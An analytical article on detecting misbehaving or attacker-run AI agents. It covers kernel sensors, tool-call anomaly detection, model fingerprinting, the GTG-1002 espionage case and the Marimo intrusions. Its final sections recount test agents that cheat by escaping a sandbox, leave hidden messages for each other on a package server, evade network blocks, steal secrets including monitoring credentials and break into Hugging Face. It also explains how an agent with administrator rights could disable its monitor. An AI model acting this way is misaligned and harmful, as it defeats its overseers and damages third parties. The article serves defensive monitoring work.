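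Google lists an "Unexpected Child Shell" detector and another that reports any use of a compiler. Both make sense for a customer-service agent, which should never compile anything, but the compiler alert would fire constantly on a coding agent. The documentation for Google's script reader does not list the user's request among its inputs. Without that request, the script reader may not be able to distinguish a clean-up the user ordered from an attempt to destroy evidence, since the same script could delete 10,000 old files in either case.

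| System | Does it read the user's request? | Does it record what new code does? | What decides? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSight | yes | program starts, files and connections | a second language model |
| Falco | no | yes, through system calls | hand-written rules |
| Prempti | no, only the declared tool call | no | hand-written rules |
| Google's runtime detectors | not mentioned | programs, scripts and libraries | rules, malware lists and machine learning |

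Neither Google's documentation nor Falco's gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so there is no way to tell whether AgentSight's extra information would save an analyst work compared with well-tuned Falco rules.

### Work that happens somewhere else

A kernel sensor covers only one machine. If an agent asks Salesforce to export a million records, the machine's kernel handles a connection to Salesforce and some incoming data, but the export runs on Salesforce's computers. The model's answer may show that the agent intended an export, but only Salesforce's log shows which records it contained. The Drift theft ran from the thief's own servers, so such a sensor would have recorded nothing.

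Short-lived machines cause another problem, because the sensor has to be running before the agent starts. Google's watcher can take up to a minute to start, so the agent that exists for 30 seconds, which was the hardest case for a baseline, could finish before the watcher recorded anything. King and colleagues avoided this by starting the sensor before the agent, each time in a fresh container, which is an isolated set of programs on a shared machine. They leave out agents that were already running when the sensor started, agents built into desktop applications, and agents launched directly on a shared machine.

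A system like AgentSight can monitor containers more easily than short-lived virtual machines. Containers normally share the host's kernel, so one sensor can stay in place while hundreds of containers start and stop. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it needs its own sensor, which has to send its records elsewhere before the machine disappears.

### Recorded prompts and the sensor's own powers

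AgentSight copies all text sent between the agent and its model, which can include customer records, unreleased code and any password a developer pastes in. Claude Code leaves this text out of its telemetry by default, but that setting has no effect on a probe that reads the text before encryption. The second model also receives some of this text, so if another company runs that model, the data leaves the organisation. A security team that installs AgentSight to prevent leaks should therefore limit who can read its logs and how long it keeps them.

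Google analyses the data in memory and keeps it only if a detector reports an incident. This is better for privacy, but it makes late investigations much harder. If no detector fired during an attack and the customer learns of it three weeks later, the data is no longer available.

Attackers also have reason to target the sensor, because it normally needs administrator rights to load its probes, and anyone who controls it can read the decrypted traffic of the programs it monitors. The kernel and the network are "tamper-proof" places to observe an agent, as Zheng and colleagues describe them, only while the agent has fewer rights than the sensor. Many developers let their coding agent install software as an administrator, and an agent with such rights could stop AgentSight or change its settings.

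Other research papers also state this condition. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which uses eBPF to track the programs and files of agents, assumes a trustworthy kernel and an agent without kernel-level privileges. Chen and colleagues assume that the monitoring runs under a separate account that the agent cannot write to. In King and colleagues' setup, the sensor shared a container with the agent, so a malicious agent could in principle have detached it. The attempt would have shown up in the log, but their detectors did not look for it. An alert for when a sensor stops reporting while its agent is still working would cover part of this gap without needing a baseline.

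## TraceAegis: learning the normal order of an agent's tool calls

AgentSight has no record of what an agent normally does, so its second model judges each session on its own. *TraceAegis*, which researchers at the National University of Singapore and the technology company Ant Group published in October 2025, describes a system that learns an agent's normal behaviour from its past tool calls. It reads them from the log of a gateway, a program that passes calls from the agent to its tools and returns the results. The log shows which tools the agent called, in what order, and each call's input and output. TraceAegis doesn't need the prompt or the model's reasoning, so a company can also use it on an agent whose supplier keeps those secret.

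### How past runs become rules

The main example is an agent for a clinic. A patient describes some symptoms, and the agent fetches a list of accepted symptom keywords. It sends the ones that apply to a tool that recommends departments, then fetches a checklist from each of those departments. Suppose two patients with ankle pain and low mood produced these runs:

- keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics, psychiatry
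- keywords, recommendation, psychiatry, orthopaedics

TraceAegis gives each tool a level based on its earliest position in any run. The keyword tool is on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. Psychiatry came fourth in one run but third in the other, so it goes on level 3 with orthopaedics. Tools on the same level may be called in any order.

TraceAegis then cuts each run into units that follow one path down the levels. Both runs contain the same two units, "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry". This greatly reduces the history the system needs. The clinic has 18 departments, so patients who need three of them could produce 4,896 sequences, but 18 units cover them all.

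Next, a language model reads each unit with its inputs and outputs, then records what the unit achieved and one set of conditions for each tool call. For example, one unit might link knee pain to orthopaedics, and another might do the same for arm pain. The model merges units with the same sequence of tools into a general rule, which keeps only the conditions found in most of them.

TraceAegis splits each new run into units in the same way and checks whether each unit has occurred before. If a unit has, a language model compares its conditions with the rule, one call at a time. Each call needs at least one condition similar in meaning to one in the rule, so "sore knee" would match "knee pain".

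### One run in the wrong order and one with the wrong department

Suppose a patient reports ankle pain, and the agent calls orthopaedics (level 3), then keywords (level 1), then recommendation (level 2). Levels never decrease in a normal run, so TraceAegis flags this one without examining the inputs. It would also flag a call to keywords followed directly by orthopaedics, because no past unit skips the recommendation.

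Now suppose a patient reports back pain, and the agent calls keywords, recommendation and psychiatry, which is a normal order. The rule for psychiatry contains conditions such as anxiety and low mood, none of which resembles back pain, so TraceAegis flags the run. Someone may have tampered with the recommendation tool, or the tool may have made a mistake. A rare but correct referral could raise the same alert, because the merged rule leaves out conditions that appeared in few past runs.

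The comparison can also be too lenient. The model has instructions to accept extra items if one item matches, so a call for both a usual file and a file of passwords might pass.

### Detection and false alarms

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They collected 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs took unfamiliar paths, for example because a user told the clinic agent to search for sensitive files or because a tool returned malicious instructions. The other half took familiar paths but made a wrong match, such as sending a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

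Five language models first classified the runs on their own, and then each was used as the model inside TraceAegis. The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate, but its precision, detection and accuracy figures fit a test with 300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs. The false alarms in this table are calculated from those figures, assuming that split.

| Model and agent | Model alone: attacks caught | Model alone: false alarms | TraceAegis: attacks caught | TraceAegis: false alarms |
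| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 233 | 15 | 289 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 227 | 12 | 280 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 233 | 6 | 291 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 147 | 7 | 280 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-27B, clinic | 228 | 157 | 280 | 108 |

TraceAegis caught more attacks in every row of the table, but in three rows it also raised more false alarms. With GPT-OSS in the clinic, it caught 58 more attacks but also raised 17 more false alarms. That is a good trade when half of all runs are attacks, as in this test, but real attacks are much rarer. TraceAegis's lowest false-positive rate in the table is 3.3%, with DeepSeek in the clinic. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 were abnormal, about 2.8% of its alerts would be correct.

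The largest gain was on wrong matches in the purchasing runs, where GPT-OSS caught 13 of 150 on its own and 130 within TraceAegis. Removing the levels cut accuracy in the clinic test from 96.5% to 70.8% with DeepSeek and from 94.7% to 42% with GPT-OSS, which is worse than random guessing. The rules became muddled without them, and one rule merged visits to three departments and left out the step for the oncology visit.

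The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where staff attacked an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in software. In one attack, a planted file made the agent write its report before it had finished its checks. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 crafted changes to the agent's path, or 94.3%. The paper doesn't report how many harmless runs TraceAegis flagged there.

### When the agent chooses its own order

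All three agents follow workflows that people designed, and they have only limited freedom to vary them. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) measures how much this matters by comparing agents by their scaffold, the program around the model that determines its tools and how it receives information. Claude 3.5 had 42 recurring procedures for fixing software bugs when it ran in a scaffold called SWE-agent, but only one when it ran in Agentless, a scripted scaffold.

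TraceAegis's order check would probably be of little use on a coding agent that is free to choose its own steps. It often edits a file, runs a test and edits again. When a run returns to an earlier tool, the published algorithm moves the tools in between up to that tool's level, so editing and testing end up on the same level and either may come first. A single run that starts with a test also puts testing on level 1 permanently. After enough varied runs, every tool may be on level 1. If so, each unit is a single call, and the order check accepts known tools in any order. The check on meaning would still apply, but its rule for "edit a file" would be vague because it would merge hundreds of unrelated tasks.

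*AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a stricter system that learns access policies from harmless runs. It wrongly rejected 12.5% of 40 harmless runs by one agent. Some of the false rejections in its tests happened because a legitimate run departed from the learned workflow.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) directly tested whether detectors work on new tasks. The main dataset had 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions across 80 tasks. Zavrak scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

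One detector received the tool names, the length of each response and a numerical code for the arguments, but not the text of the arguments or responses. It scored 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared tasks and 0.640 when the test tasks were new. It had apparently learned to recognise the tasks rather than the attacks. The same kind of detector scored 0.891 on new tasks when it was given that text instead.

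The detector with the highest score, 0.975, did not use the order of calls. It caught 92.7% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.1%. These attacks mostly changed the tools' inputs and outputs, so the order of calls gave little evidence of an attack. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best detector caught only 61.3% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of harmless sessions.

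These results are stronger than those for TraceAegis in that the main test used unfamiliar tasks. But Zavrak trained these detectors on labelled attacks, which few companies have for their own agents. The attacks in the main dataset also all targeted one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model's writing style.

*TrajAD* (2026) has a different aim. It describes a system that checks an agent's run as it proceeds and can stop it before the next step, but the common anomalies it lists are mistakes such as endless loops and invented tool parameters.

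### Four letters for every step

In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) labelled each step of an agent's run with one of four letters: X for exploring, E for executing a change, P for planning and V for verifying. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, writes a fix and runs the tests produces X-X-E-V. Deng then counted how often one letter follows another.

Deng wanted to make agents succeed more often and cost less, not to detect attacks. He analysed 347 runs of his own agent system and wrote rules that prompt the agent to change course, for example after 12 explorations in a row. He then applied the encoding to 2,000 public runs in which SWE-agent tried to fix real software bugs, succeeding in 338. In successful runs, the agent followed an edit with a check 54.2% of the time, compared with 28.1% in failed runs. The longest streak of exploration averaged 4.8 steps in successful runs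 and 11.0 in failed ones.

A security team could easily learn a baseline of these letters, but it would miss a lot because a script that fixes a bug and a script that copies customer records both count as E. Deng tried a simple anomaly detector on his 347 runs to find failed tasks. It scored 0.17 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Only 26 of the runs had failed, so the detector had few examples, but the result gives no reason to expect that it would find attacks.

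### Why a new model can break the baseline

Deng also found that models leave different patterns, which he calls behavioural fingerprints. The SWE-agent runs used three sizes of Meta's Llama model. Verification made up 26.1% of the largest model's steps, compared with 17.0% for both smaller ones. This evidence is weak because only 40 runs used the largest model, the two smaller models had nearly the same profile, and the paper elsewhere gives the largest model's share as 20.2%. The sample is also small by current standards, as *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 27,803 runs from 80 models.

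Better evidence comes from tests that try to identify an agent from its actions. Oderinwale did this for ten agents with 85.7% accuracy, against 11.1% for guessing. One model, trained on another's runs, differed from it about half as much as other pairs of models differed from each other. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents tasks that reveal whether they test their edits, how they recover from a temporary failure, and what they do when a specification contradicts a test. They identified 24 models with 91.4% to 98.9% accuracy. They needed separate reference data for each scaffold, and accuracy fell to about 80% when the test included models without reference data.

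An agent's baseline therefore depends partly on its model. Suppose file reads make up 40% of a coding agent's steps in an average session, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the team sets an alert at 70%. If the shares follow a bell curve, about 0.135% of harmless sessions exceed the limit. If the company then switches to a model that averages 60% with the same spread, about 16% of harmless sessions exceed it, more than a hundred times as many. If the new model averages 20% instead, false alarms almost disappear, but an intruder can more than triple the agent's usual share of reads without triggering an alert.

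The effect is hard to predict because it depends on both the old model and the new one. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) ran 5,760 tests with three models, keeping the agent's instructions and memory the same. Some replacements changed the agent's behaviour significantly, and others did not. All three models' self-reports showed full compliance with the agent's policies, although their decisions under pressure differed, so a team can't find out whether behaviour has changed by asking the agent.

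An agent's behaviour may also change some time after its model is replaced. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that a new model tends to copy its predecessor's habits when it receives the full history of earlier sessions. For example, a small model that normally wrote short search queries wrote more detailed ones after inheriting a larger model's history. Summarising the history greatly reduced the effect. An agent might therefore stay close to its old baseline until someone clears or shortens its history, and an analyst might not connect the new behaviour to a model change weeks earlier.

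The security team may not know that the model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that suppliers update models without changing the address customers use to reach them. A team could run tests like those of Wang and colleagues every week and treat a changed result as a reason to distrust the baseline. A model change should also affect every agent that uses the model at about the same time, whereas a stolen token would normally affect only one agent.

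For a known change, *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that the company suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and build a new one before the agent returns to work. This is safe but stops the agent's work at every update. A company that knows the date in advance could instead run the new model on copies of recent tasks in a test environment and have a provisional baseline ready for the switch. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares groups of runs and shows which kinds of action are more common in one group. An analyst could use it to examine what the new model does differently before accepting that behaviour as normal.

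Scripted agents need less of this work. The clinic agent's designers fixed the order of its calls, so a new model that follows the workflow should still pass TraceAegis's order check. But it might use different symptom keywords and fail some of the conditions.

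## Recognising an attacker's agent: Anthropic's 2025 espionage case and Sysdig's 2026 case

Attackers can also run their own agents. The victim then has no baseline for the agent and cannot see its prompts or model, only the logins and commands that reach the victim's systems. In 2025, Anthropic found spies using its own model. In 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion on the attacked machines and inferred from the commands that an agent had chosen them.

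### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The operators had built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. People approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

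A victim would mostly have seen scans by common open-source tools and, later, logins with valid passwords. Anthropic could see the operators' cover story and the tasks they gave Claude. It could also see them working on several targets at once, much as Salesforce could see the Drift thieves at many customers. But Anthropic saw only their use of Claude, so if they had run a downloadable model on their own computers, no provider would have been watching. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said she would have expected a state group to build something in-house.

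Anthropic cited two patterns as evidence that Claude was working largely alone. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands per second in its summary and corrected it the next day.) Claude also received far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took to mean that it was sorting stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person.

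The speed shows that software was sending the requests, because nobody types that fast, though Anthropic claims that it "proves" the use of an autonomous model. But a harmless customer whose agents search a large collection of code might show both patterns too, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless accounts did. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, after the individual tasks had passed as legitimate.

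### The ten-day investigation and what followed

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it. The company banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. Accounts not yet linked to the group could presumably keep working during those ten days, and in one example Claude needed only two to six hours to copy and sort a database.

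Afterwards Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers, programs that flag harmful requests, and began to prototype earlier detection of autonomous attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and explained why counting attack techniques would not have been enough. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although several low-risk actors used more than its 30 techniques. It stood out because it had an agent chain the techniques together.

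Anthropic is therefore developing signals to detect long runs of autonomous steps and cases where the model decides where to go next. It also blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, such as requests for mass data theft. Security testers need some of the same help as attackers, so Anthropic runs a verification programme that lets them keep using the models for riskier work.

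### The missing technical evidence

Outsiders could check very little of the 2025 report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can search for. He added that existing tools already detected the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in. A security specialist quoted by The Stack asked how a response team was supposed to identify an AI agent in its network.

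Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That may have helped those organisations, but nobody else could test the claims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does have a heading for indicators of compromise in its account of a Russian espionage group. It also states that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

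Beaumont's second objection is partly good news for victims, because a company that can detect a scan or a stolen password can respond without knowing whether an agent was involved. But Anthropic's report did not answer the specialist's question.

### The Marimo intrusion of 10 May 2026

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives commands, times and network addresses from an intrusion that Sysdig recorded. The intruder entered through a known flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser, and found two cloud credentials on the machine. The intruder used these to fetch a login key from AWS's secrets store. The key gave access to a bastion, a server that controls access to an internal network, and from there the intruder copied a database.

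Clark had no doubt that the attack was automated, but he conceded that good scripts also work fast, run parallel sessions and change addresses. He wanted to know whether somebody had written the commands beforehand or a model had composed them during the attack. The table shows how well two other explanations fit his observations from the bastion.

| Observation | A person with scripts | An ordinary automated tool |
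| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight sessions in 113 seconds from six addresses | Possible, if a relay changes the address | Common |
| Copied six named tables, though nothing on the bastion identified the application | Possible, after reading the list of tables | Possible, with a stock list of promising names |
| A comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do" | Possible, in a pasted note | Odd, though programmers do leave comments in scripts |
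| Markers between results, and output cut to a few dozen lines | Short output is useful, markers are not | Markers are useful, short output is not |
| Used a password 13 seconds after the command that found it | Possible but quick | Possible, if its author programmed it to read that file |

The six addresses are weaker evidence than Clark suggests. The intruder's traffic passed through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs at many locations and can send each request from a different address. One person using it would also appear at several addresses. Clark argues that no human could have worked from six addresses "at sub-second cadence", but he also puts the pace at one block of commands every ten seconds, which is enough time for a person to paste a prepared block. He also describes an attack of under an hour with a four-minute gap in the middle, but his timeline shows 69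 minutes and a gap of about 62.

Clark also emphasises the six tables, arguing that the intruder guessed their names from general knowledge of similar applications, as a language model would. But the intruder had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one, and Clark does not publish the response. The intruder may have read the names from that list instead of guessing them.

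The markers and the short output are stronger evidence of an agent together than separately. An agent needs both, because its software has to split up the results and pass them to a model that can read only so much text at once. A person pasting in commands from a chatbot could leave the same traces, but they would have had to copy results back and forth about every ten seconds, so an agent is the most likely explanation for those 113 seconds. There is much less evidence about the preceding hour, when a person may have moved the credentials from one tool to another.

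Clark calls the conclusion "clear-cut". The security company Volexity was more cautious when it judged that another group was using language models, warning in a passage quoted by The Stack that no single data point can prove this. Clark also relies on a combination of signs, but he doesn't report how often the same combination appears in attacks that people run with scripts, so it is hard to know how much weight the combination deserves.

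### Traps that test for an agent

*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes a better test, which Sysdig had in a second Marimo intrusion, on 29 May. An error message contained a planted instruction that pointed to another address, and the intruder's software requested that address. A person would probably have ignored the instruction, but a scanner that follows every link might also have requested the address, so the test is better at ruling out a person than at ruling out an ordinary tool.

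A trap that requires some writing should rule out both more reliably. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer an intruder credentials in return for information. One requires a written record of the change the intruder wants to make. The researchers used this text, and any model name the agent gave, to tell 15 models apart with 90% average accuracy. In a separate test, they identified which of four scaffolds an agent was using with 92% accuracy, partly from how long the agent waited for a slow reply. Agents told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing.

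These figures come from agents with known models and scaffolds, so they don't measure how often the traps would mistake a person for an agent. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with 19% without them.

### Why speed and constant activity are weak evidence

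Even if the victim is sure that an agent is responsible for the activity, the agent may belong to the company. In the session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded, an ordinary coding agent started 64 programs in ten seconds. The Marimo intruder sent about one block of commands in the same time, so a speed limit could easily flag a developer's coding agent and miss the intruder. Parallel sessions are no better a sign of an attack where a company lets several agents share a task.

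Treating constant activity as a sign of an attacker's agent can cause both false alarms and missed attacks. A company's own agents may work all night, while GTG-1002 mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and took weekends off, according to the usage logs that CyberScoop described. A likely reason is that people had to approve the main steps.

In the small test in *Detecting Shadow AI*, two rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every harmless program built to act like an agent. Checking whether a program contacted a known model service avoided these false alarms, but a victim usually can't check this for an attacker's agent, because the agent can contact its model from the attacker's own machine.

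Suppose a company has 10,000 agent sessions a day and one belongs to an attacker. If fast bursts of activity appear in 95% of attackers' sessions but also in 60% of the company's own, an alert on bursts produces about 6,000 false alarms a day. Now suppose a certain sequence of actions appears in only half of attackers' sessions but in just two of every 10,000 harmless ones. An alert on that sequence produces about two false alarms a day, and about 20% of its alerts are correct. These rates are invented, but they show why an alert that misses half of all attacks can still be far more useful than one based on speed.

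### Following the credentials

The Marimo intrusion contains a good candidate for such a sequence. At almost every step, the intruder used a credential found in the previous step. He found cloud credentials on the notebook machine, used them to get the bastion's login key, and then found the database password in a file on the bastion. A company's own agent normally receives the credentials it needs and has no reason to search for more.

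A single step is weaker evidence. A legitimate agent that installs software may also fetch a login key from the secret store and use it minutes later, but it would normally fetch the same key each time, from its usual network, and then install the software. The Marimo intruder first asked for a list of secrets, then sent 12 requests for secret values in 22 seconds through 11 addresses. After logging in to the bastion, he searched it for passwords and more keys. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ similarly recommends checking what happened before and after an attempted access, because an attacker often has to gain more permissions or move to another system before reaching his goal.

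To detect the sequence, the company has to combine the logs of the notebook machine, AWS, the bastion and the database. It should match them by credential, since the addresses kept changing. As in the Drift theft, the earliest alert would have been the most useful. The intruder began collecting credentials 30 seconds after connecting but did not use the cloud credentials for another 62 minutes. An alert on the first search would have left an hour to replace them, compared with less than two minutes for an alert on the bastion login.

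Guru and colleagues provide some support for watching movement between systems. Among the 832 banned accounts, using Claude for such movement was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that did so had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. The comparison includes only attackers, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate for a company's own agents.

Authorised security testers will also set off the alert, because they search for credentials and move between systems like an attacker. The company can check an alert against its list of planned tests, but it should not accept the agent's explanation, because GTG-1002 used authorised testing as its cover story. The sequence also does not prove that the agent belongs to an outsider, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

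## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: which alerts fired and how they were handled

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this. It was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Agents given one of those 198 tasks often looked for a way to cheat, and some concluded that Hugging Face might store useful material about the test.

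According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without free access to the internet. It could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI that keeps copies of public packages. The agents discovered that they could leave each other messages on this server and use flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's workers (programs that process the datasets users upload), gained administrator rights in part of its network and copied four private collections of code. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

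OpenAI had four warnings before it learned of its part in the attack, the earliest in May.

### 26 May: staff notice disallowed internet access

On 12 May an agent left a note on Artifactory asking for a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that date, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and noticed some disallowed internet access.

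A team at OpenAI knew about the message board and the internet access six weeks before the attack. The sandbox rules forbade this activity, so the team did not need a baseline to see that it was abnormal. OpenAI does not name the team, explain what it concluded or describe any response. The team may have reported the activity to security staff or treated it as a fault in a training run.

On the same day, agents in a separate research project were working with limited web access through a monitored cache. They found six publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The cache logged the agents' requests, but OpenAI mentions no alert about these requests. A narrow rule like the one for Drift's connection would have worked well here, since a research agent has little reason to log in to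 an outside service with a credential OpenAI did not give it.

### 27 June: the port sweep

A month later, a security tool flagged a port sweep inside OpenAI's research environment. A port sweep tries many network addresses to see which services answer, as an intruder might to find the next machine to attack. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

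The responders' decision is understandable, because agents taking a hacking test can be expected to scan networks. But the responders had established only who was scanning, not whether the scan was allowed. The agents had been told to exploit one specified weakness in one program, so scanning the surrounding network was outside their task. The alert was easier to dismiss because OpenAI's agents really were part of an authorised test, whereas the spies in Anthropic's 2025 case had only pretended to be authorised testers.

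The responders apparently did not know how far the agents had got. On the evening of 26 June, agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. The earliest discovery of such an account that OpenAI mentions was on 5 July. If the responders had checked the server's list of administrators on 27 June, they would probably have seen both accounts. The agents kept their access for another eight days, and from 29 June they could run their own commands on the server.

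### 5 July: the outage

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. An alert fired on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. This time they concluded that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took the server offline the same day, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

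OpenAI also removed a weakness that had made the agents hard to trace. Many research projects had used the same Artifactory credential, so the credential alone did not identify which agent had made a request. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new projects, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory.

The response to the takeover was fast, but the leaders in charge of it did not know that the message board existed or what it meant. Another team had seen the board in May, and responders had found it on 27 June, but neither finding had reached the people deciding whether it was safe to continue. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

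Three requests to outside addresses had failed on the rebuilt server the day before. OpenAI lists them in its timeline but does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. That afternoon they started a new message board, using folder names to write their messages.

Rebuilding the server removed the programs and accounts that OpenAI's agents had left there, as it would after an ordinary break-in, but the agents soon tried the same idea again. The rebuild could not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model while the old message board and the internet access were available, and some of its training had rewarded similar behaviour.

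### 19 July: unusual identity calls

The main outside check on what happened next is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

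OpenAI reports no alert from the time the agents returned to the internet until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days later. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place during that period.

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then went around them through Artifactory. A detector could have used the blocked request, but it is weak evidence alone because harmless software often tries to check for updates from inside a sandbox. The state of Artifactory was stronger evidence. According to Wijk and colleagues, one storage area contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and about 1.2 million of them had names starting with "zz", which the agents used to mark messages. A package store also grows in normal use, but a sudden rise in folders created by agents would have justified an alert.

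The alert on 19 July was for unusual identity-related calls made under Artifactory's roles. OpenAI does not say whether a fixed rule or a learned baseline raised it. Artifactory's account was well suited to a learned baseline because a package server does much the same work every day.

Responders linked the calls to ExploitGym but had no reason yet to connect them with Hugging Face. They began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of the machines running Artifactory and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but the theft shows why a sensor's credentials should not be stored where a monitored agent might reach them.

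The activity behind this alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, though some of the agents used key material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI therefore discovered its role in the attack while investigating something else. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had stored files, and they told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion into its systems. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

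### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The company credits the detection to a pipeline in which a language model triages its security telemetry to separate signals that look real from the daily noise. Correlating several of these signals revealed the compromise.

Suppose a company has 5,000 workers and monitors each one for three signals: starting a shell, reading a file of credentials, and making a type of cloud call it has never made before. If each signal appears on 2% of workers on a normal day, analysts receive 300 alerts that day. If the signals were independent, all three would appear on the same worker about once every 25 days. An alert that combines all three therefore deserves a much higher severity than an alert for any one of them.

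Real signals are not independent, since a new software version could set off all three on hundreds of workers in an hour. A language model might recognise the cause if it can read the release plan, which a fixed formula would ignore. Hugging Face has not published its model's instructions, how many alerts the model discards or how often it is wrong, so outsiders cannot calculate the pipeline's precision.

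The disclosure presents the detection as a success, but the company's fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July, is less favourable. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security had produced signals, including its analysis of running programs and the system that collects its security logs. But the alerts' severity did not rise as it should have, and the signals were not combined into a single picture while the attack was running.

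The correlation probably happened but came late, which would explain why the disclosure credits it and noze's summary describes it as missing. OpenAI dates the first theft of data from a Hugging Face worker to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action came almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary gives the time of the first signal or of the first human response to one, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to the software and how much to the weekend.

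The company has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This helps only if the signal is rated high-severity, and according to noze, the July alerts were not.

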